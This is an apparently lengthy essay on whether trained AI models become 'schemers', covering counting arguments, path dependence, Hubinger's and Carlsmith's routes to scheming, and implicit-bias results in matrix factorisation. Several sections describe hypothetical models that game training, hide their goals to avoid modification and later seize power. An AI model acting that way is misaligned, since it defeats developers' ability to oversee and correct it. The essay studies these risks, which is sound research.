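Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, which assigns every possible outcome the same probability when there is no reason to favour any. It works for dice, they argue, because people make dice so that each face is equally likely to land up. If we applied it to the angles at which a falling die comes to rest, we would expect dice to stop on their corners. If we divided the possibilities into "it happens" and "it doesn't", every event would have a probability of 50 per cent.

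*Counting arguments in AI safety*, a post from May 2026, makes the point with Bertrand's paradox. We draw an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle, then a random chord (a straight line joining two points on the circle), and want to know how likely the chord is to be longer than a side of the triangle. If we choose the chord's two endpoints at random, the probability is 1/3. If we choose a random radius and then a random point on it as the chord's midpoint, the probability is 1/2. If we choose the midpoint at random from the whole disc, it is 1/4. Each method spreads probability evenly over a different set of options, so the question has no answer until we know how the chord is drawn. The post draws the same lesson for the goals of future AI systems, though its author, unlike Belrose and Pope, thinks counting arguments can still provide some evidence.

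Avoiding indifference altogether is hard. Carlsmith imagines a town of 1,000 people where we know only that one resident is the murderer. The probability that any particular resident did it seems to be about 1 in 1,000. Belrose answers that a detective should look for other evidence, and that in this case we have a reason to treat individual people as the units. The second point is stronger, because goals do not come in natural units. It is unclear whether wanting paperclips and wanting steel paperclips should count as one goal or two.

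A simplicity prior is one way to choose the units. In the comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that counting and simplicity are two ways of describing the same thing. "The goal is" is a shorter string than "The goal is helpfulness", and if a program stops at "is", whatever bits come next in memory will supply the goal, so the shorter string covers many possible goals. Carlsmith also notes that people sometimes present the strict counting argument as one about simplicity.

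A reviewer of the essay asked what counting adds once goals are weighted by simplicity. If each extra bit halves the probability, counting adds nothing that description length doesn't already account for. A 40-bit opening string has a total weight of 2^−40 whether we treat it as one short description or as all the programs that begin with it. Someone who accepts such a prior therefore cannot cite the large number of schemers and the simplicity of their goals as two separate reasons for concern.

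Belrose and Pope also parody the simplicity argument. In their version, an overfitting network could do something very simple outside the training set, such as always giving the same answer, so a preference for simplicity should favour overfitting. This parody is much weaker because, as Carlsmith replies, fitting the training data and then switching to a completely different function everywhere else does not seem simple.

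### Whether a model has a goal to count

One could try to defend counting goals without defending counting functions. The philosopher Michael Huemer proposes restricting the principle of indifference to variables that explain the others. If a model stored its goal in a separate component, and the goal explained its behaviour, one could spread probability evenly over goals but not over behaviours, and the comparison with overfitting would fail.

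Belrose and Pope reject Huemer's view and also deny that models have goals of this kind. They expect a model to learn many habits that different situations trigger, and they regard a goal as a description that people apply to the resulting behaviour. They argue that a general-purpose planner with an interchangeable goal would be inefficient, because it would have to keep information that is useless for its current task.

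Belrose and Pope add that even an explicit internal objective may not describe what a system does. In one example, a hospital planner uses a language model to propose operation plans and a classifier to pick the one least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. With enough proposals, the planner would find plans that fool the classifier, such as telling staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. Belrose and Pope see no reason why it would hack its own server or blackmail the hospital, even though its internal objective is to minimise the predicted risk of a lawsuit.

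Several replies dispute this. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, points out that evolution shaped whole organisms rather than training their parts separately, yet produced very modular ones. Carlsmith observes that people buy tickets to New York because they want to go there and can represent that aim explicitly, so goals sometimes explain behaviour. Another commenter notes that assuming a chess program is trying to win is a far more compact way to predict its moves than a table of its habits.

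Scheming also does not require a separate goal component. Belrose and Pope accept that two models with different goals must behave differently in some possible situation. We can therefore describe a schemer entirely by its behaviour, as a model that acts well in training and seizes power when it can. Their view of goals removes one justification for spreading probability evenly over a list of goals, but we cannot infer from it which behaviour to expect in situations that training never covered.

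### The dispute over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

The argument revived after Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which predicts that any superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone. According to the book's online resources, an AI would pursue something other than what its developers trained it to pursue because "there are many ways to perform well in training."

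The reviewer who had asked about counting objected that this answer would also imply that image classifiers and chatbots cannot work. Yet chatbots follow instructions in languages that their instruction training did not cover. In the video game with the gold coin, moving the coin in just a couple of per cent of training episodes was enough to make the agent go for it, although astronomically many stranger rules would also have fitted those episodes. A defender of the book's position replied that under any reasonable estimate of a network's prior, the unwanted ways of generalising still vastly outweigh the wanted ones. This reply repeats the claim about parameter space with no better support.

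In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares the case in Yudkowsky and Soares's book to a creationist argument. Creationists calculate that a working protein is too improbable to arise by chance, but they ignore that evolution modifies proteins that already work. Yudkowsky and Soares call an AI's preferences "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", however it was trained. Gyges thinks this makes sense only if one imagines drawing a mind at random from an enormous space. Developers instead start from existing systems and data that people produced, and they can study each model before building the next.

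In the comments on *Counting arguments in AI safety*, one reader argued that friendly goals would be rare in almost any space one might choose. The author called this a counting argument about counting arguments and replied, by analogy, that hardly any of the possible genomes for animals at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce legs, yet evolution produces legs easily.

These analogies work well against anyone who treats an AI as a random draw from all possible minds, but less well against Hubinger. Evolution favoured legs because they helped animals to survive, but Hubinger's schemer and honest model score equally well, so selecting for high scores cannot separate them. Gyges's point about where training starts still applies. A model that has learned from a vast amount of human writing may begin much closer to some motivations than to others, and a count over all possible goals leaves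 this out.

### Getting from no evidence to 0.1 per cent

Even if counting provides no evidence that models will scheme, putting the probability at 0.1 per cent requires evidence that they won't. Belrose and Pope briefly offer some. Deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would struggle with the long chains of reasoning that scheming seems to need. Networks also tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change slightly, while a schemer must change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle cues.

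Neither point is strong enough to support such a low figure. A model that writes out its reasoning can follow a long chain one step at a time, even if its network is shallow. An honest model must also react sharply to small changes in its input, such as an added "not" in an instruction.

Carlsmith points out that Belrose and Pope leave out the arguments for scheming that depend on the path of training. A model might acquire a goal before it understands that it is in training, then start scheming to protect that goal once it does. Or a model's goals might be slightly wrong early in training, and gradient descent might turn it into a schemer because that is easier than correcting the goals. Both possibilities are more plausible if many different goals can lead to scheming, but neither assumes that training draws from a list of finished models.

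## The view that the course of training decides the outcome

One can follow a model through training and work out what gradient descent would change at each stage, instead of comparing finished models. This is worth doing if training is path-dependent. Hebbar and Hubinger (2022), in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, define path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of the training process and its dynamics. They consider models that all do well in training and ask whether the route a model took affects what it does on other inputs. They were mostly agnostic about the answer and wrote the post to encourage experiments.

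### The parts of path dependence

Hebbar and Hubinger divide path dependence into eight properties, which they expect, without proof, to occur together. The simplest is variation between runs, which is whether the finished models generalise differently when someone trains the same network on the same data several times and changes only the random seed, which sets things like the initial weights. A related property is sensitivity to small changes in the setup, such as differences in implementation details between two laboratories training similar models.

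If the models do differ, they may vary gradually or fall into distinct clusters. For example, if many language models were tested on five closely related reasoning questions and formed clusters, each model might answer yes to all five or no to all five. The clusters are stable if a model enters one early in training and stays there. The effect of a small change to its weights would then fade as training continued, while a large enough change would move it permanently into the other cluster.

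Another property is the survival of circuits, the parts of a network that perform particular pieces of its computation. At one extreme, early circuits always survive, and the final model still uses them for whatever part of the task they first solved. Inspecting the model halfway through training would then reveal a lot about the final model. At the other extreme, better circuits often replace early ones, and a model's high-level properties can change drastically near the end of training.

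The list also includes the lack of a closed-form bias. A closed form could be as simple as predicting the circuit with fewer connections, or it could combine size with depth or modularity. Without one, the only way to predict the result is in stages, by working out which circuits form in the first 10 per cent of training, using those to work out what forms in the next 10 per cent, and so on.

Carlsmith thinks that grouping all this under one name is confusing. He separates three questions, which can have different answers: whether a different random start would change the result, whether a slightly different setup would, and whether it matters that gradient descent has to build a model piece by piece. If a laboratory found its networks by random draws instead of training, half of them might sort by colour and half by shape. The results would vary a lot between runs, even though the prior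 was fixed and no network had a training history. Variation between runs is therefore not enough to refute a fixed prior. Conversely, every run could produce the same result because of the order in which gradient descent has to build things. Carlsmith compares this to evolution, which may have trouble producing wheels because it has to proceed in increments.

### Why the course of training might or might not matter

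In one mechanism that Hebbar and Hubinger propose for path dependence, features learned early can remove the gradient for later ones. Gradient descent changes the weights only while there is error left to reduce, so a feature that solves the task early can prevent another from being learned.

For example, suppose a model outputs a × colour + b × shape, and the correct output is +1 for a blue triangle and −1 for a red square. The colour input is +3 for blue and −3 for red, and the shape input is +1 for a triangle and −1 for a square, so colour is the stronger signal. If a and b both start at 0, each training step changes a three times as much as b, and training converges to a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, where the error is zero. The trained model outputs −0.9 + 0.1 = −0.8 for a red triangle, so it classifies the triangle by its colour rather than its shape.

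Now suppose training begins with grey shapes, whose colour input is 0. The model can only use shape, so b rises to 1. When training switches to blue triangles and red squares, the model already classifies them correctly, so a stays at 0. This model outputs +1 for a red triangle, so it classifies by shape. Both models fit the coloured images perfectly, and they differ only because the second was trained on grey shapes first.

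The post proposes two other mechanisms. There may be several stable ways of dividing up the world, each good enough that training keeps whichever it finds first. Some abilities also need a long chain of parts that are useless on their own, so gradient descent is unlikely to build the first one.

However, late reorganisations could erase early structure. The standard example is grokking, in which a network trained on an arithmetic task does badly on new problems for a long time and then learns the exact algorithm. In a talk, Hubinger takes this as a sign that earlier training didn't matter. Grokking disappeared without weight decay, a steady pressure towards smaller weights. This fits the colour and shape example, where even slight weight decay would slowly move the second model from (0, 1) to very near (0.3, 0.1), wiping out the effect of the grey shapes. Hebbar and Hubinger also wonder whether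 advanced models will develop general-purpose circuits late in training that handle more cases per parameter and displace much of what the models learned earlier.

Path dependence would also be low if only one way of dividing up the world worked well, or if low-error paths connected most solutions, as many people expect in a space with so many dimensions. Even then, training might stop before following such a path. Hubinger's talk also cites as evidence for low path dependence the similarity that Mingard and colleagues found between SGD and random sampling. But *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* notes in a footnote that one author mostly disbelieves the qualitative conclusions people draw from that work.

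### Consistency over time and between runs

One can try to predict a finished model by inspecting it halfway through training or by looking at the result of another run. Hebbar and Hubinger leave open whether one method works only when the other fails, and Hubinger told an audience that both could work at once. The two may seem to trade off because, if early accidents decide the outcome, the halfway point is informative but other runs are not. The reverse is true if late reorganisations bring every run to the same place.

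Both methods work in the example with colour and shape. When training starts from zero on the coloured images, a is three times b at every step, so the model relies on colour from the beginning and every run reaches the same result. Both methods could also fail if every run reorganised late in training but the result depended on chance.

The example also shows that runs can agree with each other and still be easy to divert, since a short phase with grey shapes changed the outcome. Two readers of the post argued about a similar case. One would have bet that most current architectures have basically no path dependence, because results replicate so well. The other described a small network trained on toy data with an extra penalty on large weights for about 100 steps. For at least 5,000 steps after the penalty was removed, the network kept an unusual boundary between the classes that ordinary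 training did not produce. The first reader accepted that a deliberate push could do this but wouldn't call it path dependence, because the path hardly matters if nobody interferes.

### Hubinger's route to a schemer

Hubinger argues that gradient descent would tend to produce schemers even if the outcome depended on the path. The talk compares kinds of model by how many changes it takes to reach each one and how much each change improves performance. It considers only the most plausible path to each kind. For a schemer, the path is:

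1. Early in training, the model picks up rough goals that go along with high scores, such as moving to the right of the screen, where the gold coin usually is.
2. Gradient descent improves the model's goals and its knowledge of the world together, because work on either one brings diminishing returns.
3. The model learns that it is in training and what training rewards. It now knows more about the intended goal than its own rough goals reflect, so it would score better if it acted on that knowledge.
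4. Gradient descent makes the rough goals long-term. A model that wanted gold coins in the current episode now wants them for ever. It reasons that it will get more of them if training leaves its goals alone, so it does exactly what training rewards.
5. The goals "crystallize". Any long-term goal would now lead to the same behaviour, so gradient descent has no more reason to change them.

To produce an internally aligned model, gradient descent would have to perfect the model's goals before step 3. Hubinger thinks this is unlikely unless the intended goal is very simple, because most early gains come from learning about the world. As evidence, he notes in the talk that developers use much more computation to pre-train a language model to predict text than to fine-tune it for particular behaviour. He conceded to a questioner that it is unclear what this implies about whether the model's goals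 or its knowledge of the world would be finished first.

A corrigibly aligned model could form after step 3 if gradient descent replaced the rough goals with a pointer to what the model has learned about the intended goal. But the pointer might at first point to the wrong thing, such as whatever the person in a certain chair says, and each such error lowers the score until more training corrects it. A schemer avoids this slow correction because it immediately acts on anything it learns about the intended goal.

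Carlsmith doesn't see why gradient descent couldn't skip the slow process and move directly to a non-schemer's goal that earns full reward. He also objects that the talk neglects reward-seekers, which would use their knowledge of training just as fully. Hubinger had argued that a model is unlikely to care about reward itself, because reward is complicated to specify in terms of the model's environment and training could include cases where the recorded reward doesn't match the intended behaviour. The second reason is weak, because training can penalise a model for chasing a number stored on a computer but not for seeking whatever determines its updates.

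The order of events in training can also give reason for optimism. Wheaton argues in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* that long-term goals and awareness of being in training are very unlikely to arise during pre-training, and that the dangerous orderings are unlikely in fine-tuning. If a model understands and adopts the intended goal before it has long-term goals of its own, it has nothing to protect by scheming.

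Crystallisation is doubtful too. Training keeps adjusting a schemer to perform better, and if the model's goals aren't cleanly separated from its skills, those adjustments could change the goals as well. Carlsmith adds that because the content of the goal no longer affects the score, the goal could drift from one long-term aim to another. The model would still be a schemer, but scheming would no longer serve its purpose of protecting the model's goal. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* suggests that if a schemer never needs to do anything in training except get reward, it might lose its unused tendencies and become a reward-seeker.

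### Carlsmith's two routes

In *Arguments for/against scheming that focus on the path that SGD takes*, Carlsmith distinguishes two ways a model could come to have a schemer's goal. Both involve training-gaming, where a model aims for a high score because it understands how training works. In the first, the model acquires an ambitious long-term goal for reasons unrelated to training-gaming, and the goal leads it to game training once it knows it is in training. In the second, gradient descent gives the model such a goal because training-gaming raises its score. Hubinger's story is an example of the second.

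The first route needs a reason for the model's goal to extend beyond the episode, and Carlsmith considers this one of the route's weaker parts. Curiosity or a desire for power may be useful in many episodes, but training rewards them only for what they achieve within each one. Developers can also train against longer-term goals, for example by offering the model more gold coins after the episode if it gives some up now. A model with such a goal that did not yet understand training would take the offer and score badly, and training would then change it.

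Once the model understood training, it might refuse the offer in order to hide its goal. Developers may not know when that point comes, and a model pre-trained on a huge amount of text may already be close to it. Goals can also form later, for instance if a capable model reflects on a jumble of impulses and decides what it wants. Developers may also be encouraging long-term goals themselves. Training a model to refuse to help with a bomb that won't go off for decades arguably teaches it to care about what happens after the episode.

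The second route starts with a model that has just come to understand training but whose goal earns slightly less than the maximum reward. Gradient descent then moves the model to the nearest goal that earns the maximum, meaning roughly the easiest one to reach. The argument is that this will probably be a schemer's goal.

The main obstacle is that gradient descent responds only to the effects of tiny changes. Making a model care about slightly more of the future may bring no benefit if it still couldn't escape modification within that time. Gradient descent would then have no incremental path from a short-term goal to an unlimited one. Carlsmith compares this to slightly adjusting the synapses of a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family, to try to make him care about the very distant future. But he isn't confident in the objection, since similar intuitions would suggest that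 eyes could not evolve. A model might also have many drives, including a weak long-term one that already leads to some training-gaming, and gradient descent could gradually strengthen it.

If such gradual changes are possible, the number of schemer-like goals becomes important again. Carlsmith returns to the example of Bob's town, which has so many more Chinese restaurants than Mexican ones that the one nearest Bob's house is probably Chinese. This argument drops the strict counting argument's assumption that training is equally likely to pick each high-scoring model, but it does assume that the distances are independent. If all the Chinese restaurants are in one district, the distance to that district matters most. Carlsmith notes that schemers' goals may be clustered in the same way, because reaching any of them from a short-term goal means extending the model's concern beyond the episode.

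Early training will also have pushed the model towards the intended goal. A model that has learned to collect round gold things needs only a small correction to collect gold coins, and one with a slightly odd concept of honesty needs only to have that concept corrected. Non-schemers have a bigger advantage if the model has no separate goal component, only interconnected habits formed in short episodes. Gradient descent would then have to redirect all of those habits to produce a schemer, and perhaps add new mechanisms for strategic reasoning. Longer episodes could reduce this advantage, because a model trained on month-long tasks has already learned to consider distant consequences.

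Some pairs of motivations are close to each other. For example, a model might seek reward only in the current episode, or it might seek reward for every model that shares its weights. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?* describes these two motivations as very similar to each other, unlike those of a paperclip maximiser and an instruction-following model.

### Local steps and lasting effects

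Gradient descent always works by local changes, even in linear regression, where one can calculate the result without tracking them. Most steps in these arguments rely only on the changes being local. A model could form rough goals, learn about training while those goals were still imperfect, and then change in whichever direction raised its score fastest. This sequence could occur in every run, whatever the random seed.

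But these steps only show that a model becomes a schemer at some point. For it to remain one until the end of training, early structure has to last, and this does require strong path dependence. Carlsmith describes how training might instead produce a schemer first and then slowly turn it into a reward-seeker, which needs less reasoning to reach the same score. He also describes the reverse, where training turns a reward-seeker into a schemer because the preference for simple goals is strong enough. In both cases, one could ignore the path and compare the finished models.

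The second route gets around the objection about tiny changes by relying on the idea that a space with so many dimensions usually contains some gradual path to a higher-scoring model. But the same idea is a major reason to think that the course of training doesn't matter, because it would give gradient descent a way out of scheming as well as a way in. One possible answer is that moving into scheming raises reward, but a schemer that already earns full reward can't gain any by leaving. Only weaker pressures, such as weight decay or a preference for less reasoning, could then move it. Whether it stayed a schemer would depend on how strong those pressures were and how long training lasted.

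Carlsmith guesses that the path of training matters, and he thinks scheming is more likely if it does. In his view, a direct comparison of finished models favours non-schemers because scheming takes extra reasoning, so a schemer is most likely to arise if training finds a suitable goal early and gets stuck there. Evidence against a fixed prior would therefore undermine Hubinger's simplicity argument, but it would not reassure Carlsmith.

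### Path dependence belongs to a training process

A reader of *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* questioned whether deep learning as a whole can be called path-dependent or not, since some training processes may be highly path-dependent and others not. Proving that a given process is not path-dependent would be hard, because it would require showing that the models it produces behave in essentially the same way on essentially all inputs. Someone agreed in a reply that path dependence probably varies, and added that developers should treat it as something they can influence.

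Another reader expected the answer to depend on whether a model's behaviour affects its later training data. Behaviour has this effect in reinforcement learning, where an early accident can change what the model experiences next, but not when a model learns to predict a fixed body of text. Developers often use both methods on the same system, so pre-training could be consistent from run to run while the reinforcement learning that follows is not.

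The *AI Goals Forecast*, one of AI 2027's forecasts about advanced AI, suggests that a model's final goals may also be path-dependent, with the result of reinforcement learning depending on the "prior" over goals that pre-training creates. This prior may not be fixed, because reinforcement learning could gradually change the pre-trained model's goals into different ones, whereas data in the fixed-prior formula can only eliminate solutions.

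## What the proof against norms rules out and what it leaves standing

Hebbar and Hubinger count the lack of a closed-form bias as one part of path dependence, so a proof that some natural formula fails to describe the bias can look like evidence that the outcome depends on the course of training. The best-known such proof concerns norms in matrix completion, the problem of filling in a matrix's missing entries, which is far simpler than training a language model.

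### Two conjectures about filling in a matrix

A film service could arrange its ratings in a matrix with a row for each viewer and a column for each film. Most entries would be missing, and the service would want to predict them. One method writes the matrix as a product of two others, W = W₂W₁, starts both factors near zero, and runs gradient descent until the product matches the observed entries. This trains a two-layer neural network with no non-linear units. If the factors' shared dimension is large enough, their product can be any matrix, so infinitely many products fit the observations and the training bias determines which one gradient descent finds.

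Theorists describe the candidate matrices by their singular values, the factors by which a matrix stretches vectors along perpendicular directions. The rank is the number of singular values above zero, and the nuclear norm is their sum. If each rating were just the viewer's generosity multiplied by the film's quality, the matrix would have rank 1.

In *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017) conjectured that with small enough steps and a start close enough to zero, gradient descent on a matrix's factors reaches the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm among those that fit the data. Their experiments gave good evidence for this. They generated 150,000 three-by-three problems and discarded those with no valid solution. On most of the rest, gradient descent from small starting weights ended near the minimum norm, and the deviations were small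 enough to be numerical error. On a public set of about 100,000 film ratings, the method reached a nuclear norm of 8,876, compared with a minimum of 8,391 and 20,912 for gradient descent on the matrix entries.

Gunasekar and colleagues could prove the conjecture only when the measurements commute. Each measurement corresponds to a matrix, and two matrices commute if multiplying them in either order gives the same result. In that case, the final solution depends only on the total push from each measurement during training. When the matrices don't commute, the order of the pushes also matters. The researchers noted that an erratic enough sequence of pushes could then steer training almost anywhere, but they expected real gradients to change too smoothly for that.

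Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019) tested deeper factorisations in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* and came to doubt the conjecture. They multiplied three or four matrices instead of two and tried to recover random 100-by-100 matrices of rank 5 or 10. With few observed entries, the deeper products were much more accurate. A bias towards small nuclear norm gave no reason to expect this, since they also showed that the proof for commuting measurements works at any depth. The solutions found by factorisation had larger nuclear norms than necessary but were closer to low rank. This difference appeared only when observations were scarce. With plenty of observations, the matrix of lowest rank is usually also the one with the smallest nuclear norm, so no experiment can distinguish the two biases.

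Their analysis of the training steps explains the effect of depth. In a product of N matrices, each singular value changes at a rate proportional to its size raised to the power 2 − 2/N. Suppose two singular values are 0.1 and 0.01, and the data push equally on both. With one matrix, they grow at the same speed. With two, the larger grows 10 times as fast, and with three, about 22 times as fast. Large singular values therefore grow quickly while small ones stay near zero, which keeps the rank low. Arora and colleagues suspected that no norm would capture this. They conjectured, in a form that later work made precise, that for every norm there is some set of observations on which gradient descent fails to minimise that norm.

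### The two-by-two example

Razin and Cohen settled the dispute in 2020 with a matrix of four entries. The top-right and bottom-left entries have the observed value 1, the bottom-right entry has the observed value 0, and the top-left entry is missing. Call the network's current entries a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row. The loss is

ℓ = ½[(b − 1)² + (c − 1)² + d²],

and a does not appear in it.

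The proof follows the determinant, ad − bc, under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The absolute value of the determinant is the product of the singular values. Each singular value changes at a rate that shrinks along with it, so one that starts above zero never reaches zero. The determinant therefore never crosses zero and keeps its initial sign.

If that sign is positive, ad > bc throughout training. As the fit improves, b and c approach 1 and d approaches 0, so a must grow very large in size to keep ad above bc. For example, when the loss is 0.00005, the three squared errors add up to 0.0001, so no single error can exceed 0.01. Then b and c are at least 0.99 and d is at most 0.01 in size. Since ad must exceed 0.98, a must be at least about 98 in size. In general, the size of a grows at least roughly as 1/√(2ℓ), so cutting the loss by a factor of 100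 multiplies the bound by 10. Every exact solution has determinant −1, and a network whose determinant starts positive can approach zero loss only if a grows without bound.

No norm can stay bounded as a grows without limit. By the triangle inequality, the norm of the whole matrix is at least the norm of the part containing a, minus the norm of the part containing b, c and d. The first part's norm grows in proportion to a, and the second's stays bounded. The same reasoning works for quasi-norms, with an extra constant. Here every norm fails on the same data set, whereas Arora and colleagues had suggested only that each norm fails on some data set.

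Meanwhile the matrix gets closer and closer to rank 1. Rank itself is too coarse to show this, because every exact solution has rank 2. Razin and Cohen use effective rank, which treats the singular values as shares of their total, computes the entropy of those shares, and raises e to that power. Two equal singular values give an effective rank of 2, and if one dwarfs the other, the result is close to 1. For matrices that fit the observations exactly, the numbers are:

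| Missing entry | Singular values | Nuclear norm | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.62 and 0.62 | 2.24 | 1.80 |
| 10 | 10.10 and 0.10 | 10.20 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 100.01 and 0.01 | 100.02 | 1.001 |

Minimising the nuclear norm would set the missing entry to 0, while minimising effective rank would make it as large as possible. Gradient flow from a positive start minimises effective rank.

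Under the usual ways of drawing weights, a random start has a positive determinant with probability one half. Multiplying one row of a random matrix by −1 flips the sign of its determinant, and if the distribution is symmetric about zero, the flipped matrix is just as likely as the original. Shrinking the starting weights doesn't change this probability, since it leaves the sign unchanged. If the determinant starts negative, nothing prevents the network from reaching an exact solution with a modest top-left entry, and the theorem doesn't imply that the norms will grow.

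The theorem covers linear networks on data that Razin and Cohen chose so that norm and rank conflict. If the bottom-right observation is 0.01 instead of 0, the missing entry only has to reach about 100 for the matrix to have rank 1. The nuclear norm is then 100.01, still about 50 times the minimum. If that observation is 1, the conflict disappears, because the all-ones matrix has both the lowest rank and the smallest nuclear norm. The proof also requires infinitely small steps, since a finite step could change the determinant's sign. It assumes that the starting factors are balanced in size, which is only approximately true of small random weights. In experiments with ordinary gradient descent, the missing entry grew as predicted at first, then grew less after a point that depended on the depth, the step size and the starting weights.

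### Greedy learning in place of a norm

The example does not strictly refute the 2017 conjecture, which assumed that training converges to a finite solution. *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (Li, Luo and Lyu, 2020) gives a counterexample that meets this assumption, using a four-by-four matrix whose observed entries are all 1 or 100. The missing entries can be filled in to give a matrix of rank 2 with a nuclear norm of 400, or one of rank 1 with a nuclear norm of 20,002. Gradient flow from an infinitesimally small initialization converges to the rank-1 solution.

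They also proposed a replacement for the norm. Under some technical assumptions, gradient flow from a tiny initialization follows the same path as a procedure they call greedy low-rank learning. The procedure first looks for the best rank-1 fit. If that is not good enough, it adds a tiny component in the direction that reduces the loss fastest and trains again at rank 2. It keeps raising the rank this way until it fits the data.

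The case where every entry is observed shows why this happens. If the product of the factors starts at scale α, a component of size μ stays near zero until about time ln(1/α)/(2μ), then rises quickly to its full value. If α is one millionth, a component of size 4 appears at about time 1.7 and one of size 1 at about time 6.9. If training stopped at time 4, the network would have learned only the component of size 4.

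This behaviour depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into steps. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) finds that a simplified version of Muon, a newer optimiser, does not learn one component at a time, whereas gradient flow does.

Greedy learning follows a definite order that does not vary between runs. Li and colleagues prove that as the starting weights shrink towards zero, almost every starting point leads to the same trajectory. The symmetric matrices they study cannot have a negative determinant, so the runs cannot split into two groups by the sign of the determinant at the start. One could predict the finished model from another run, or by running the greedy procedure, without needing a function that the finished model minimises.

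### Beyond linear networks

Vardi and Shamir considered all functions of the weights, not only norms, for the single ReLU neuron whose final weights differed across three data sets that the same weights fit. They asked whether training always ends at the weights that minimize some function, among all the weights that fit the data. They proved that any such function must have the same value everywhere except possibly at zero, so it can't predict which weights training will reach.

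The construction shows why. One training example has a correct answer of 0. The neuron's output for it is positive at first, so gradient descent lowers the third weight. Once the neuron's input for that example falls below zero, the output is exactly 0, the example stops contributing to the gradient, and the third weight stays where it is. With an activation function that always increases, examples never stop contributing in this way, and if gradient flow reaches zero loss, it ends at the set of weights closest to its starting point among those that fit the data, as in linear regression.

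Vardi and Shamir suggest looking for a function that also depends on the data. A trivial example equals 0 for the weights that training reaches on a given data set and 1 for all others. This function is always correct but explains nothing, so the claim that a bias "has a formula" is informative only if the formula is simpler than training itself.

In *Can Implicit Bias Explain Generalization?*, Dauber, Feder and colleagues (2020) studied convex problems, in which every local minimum is a global one. They built a smooth function with a flat region of equally good solutions, where gradient descent does not stop at the solution nearest its starting point, and used it to show that no reasonable penalty function describes SGD across all such problems. They also ruled out a large class of penalties that depend on the distribution of the data. In their strongest example, a huge set of solutions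 share the same training loss and penalty, and SGD's choice among them is effectively arbitrary. SGD still does well on new data, as standard theorems guarantee. The problems are artificial, but they show that a learner can generalise well without any penalty function that accounts for it.

### What might replace norms

Norms still describe the training bias in some settings. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, uses them for linear prediction and for classes that a flat boundary can separate, and explains how the choice of parameters determines which norm applies. Commuting parametrisations also remain useful. *Understanding the Implicit Regularization of Gradient Descent in Over-parameterized Models* (2025) describes a general result that gradient flow on a commuting parametrisation is equivalent to another known algorithm with an explicit regularising function. For ReLU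 units, *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) describes the bias exactly for one or two neurons on sufficiently high-dimensional data, and shows how it relates to the smallest ℓ2 norm. This fits Vardi and Shamir's finding that the ℓ2 norm approximately describes the bias for one neuron.

In other settings, the step size changes what training minimises. *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability* (2025) compares training with small and large steps. Small steps favour solutions with a small norm, while large steps favour solutions where the loss curves gently. In a simple network with one training example, the two kinds of solution generally differ, and neither is enough for the best performance on new data.

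*Implicit regularization of normalized gradient descent* (2026) has an even smaller example. The loss is (xy − 1)², so any pair of numbers with a product of 1 is a solution. Normalised gradient descent, which ignores how steep the slope is, almost surely ends at (1, 1) or (−1, −1) if the step sizes are suitable, whatever the initial imbalance between x and y. Ordinary gradient flow preserves that imbalance, measured as x² − y², so from (2, 0) it ends at about (2.06, 0.49). But if the network uses only the product xy, it behaves the same at all these solutions.

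In larger networks, the starting weights can affect behaviour. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, trained image classifiers from starting weights of many different scales. With plain SGD and small steps, all the networks fitted more than 99.5 per cent of the training data, but test accuracy fell from 85.0 per cent at the smallest scale to 58.6 per cent at the largest. Training for 5,000 passes over the data barely changed this gap. With Adam, a common optimiser that adapts its step sizes, the gap was about 4 points. A well-tuned SGD recipe with larger steps, momentum, weight decay and altered copies of the images removed the gap and reached 94.2 per cent test accuracy. The theorems about gradient flow therefore describe the conditions in which the starting weights matter most, but practitioners rarely train that way.

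Researchers can also try to measure training's implicit bias instead of deriving a formula for it. In *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026) treat a trained network as if it had minimised its loss plus an unknown penalty. At such a minimum, the penalty's gradient must cancel the remaining gradient of the loss, so they fit a penalty that does this. The method recovers ℓ1 and ℓ2 penalties that they added on purpose, and the ℓ2-like effect that theory predicts when training stops early. The fitted penalty can also depend on the data. But the researcher has to choose a family of penalties in advance, and a close match doesn't prove that training with the penalty would reproduce the original network.

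Two further proposals replace norms on weights with measures of complexity. Jacot (2025), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, defines a measure on functions based on how fast the smallest circuit for a function must grow as the approximation becomes more accurate. For functions hard enough to need rapidly growing circuits, the measure behaves like a norm up to a constant factor. Jacot then relates it to a measure on the weights of residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to the layer before. Minimising this second measure would find a circuit no larger than about the square of the smallest possible size. If the smallest circuit had 1,000 gates, the one found would have at most about a million, ignoring constants. It has yet to be proved that gradient descent gets near this minimum. For linear functions, Jacot's first measure is a quasi-norm on matrices,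 so gradient flow cannot be minimising it on Razin and Cohen's network. Their theorem does not apply to residual networks with ReLU units.

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) proposes that networks behave like good compressors, which minimise the length of a rule plus the length of a list correcting its mistakes. In an invented example, a shortcut takes 20 bits to describe and 0.1 bits per training example to correct, while the full rule takes 100 bits and makes no mistakes. The shortcut has the shorter total below 800 examples, and the full rule has the shorter total above that. On a partly synthetic benchmark, networks switched features in the same order as the best compressors. The data here change which rule the network learns, but this does not violate the constant-odds property, which applies only to rules that fit the data equally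 well.

### From "no norm" to "no fixed prior"

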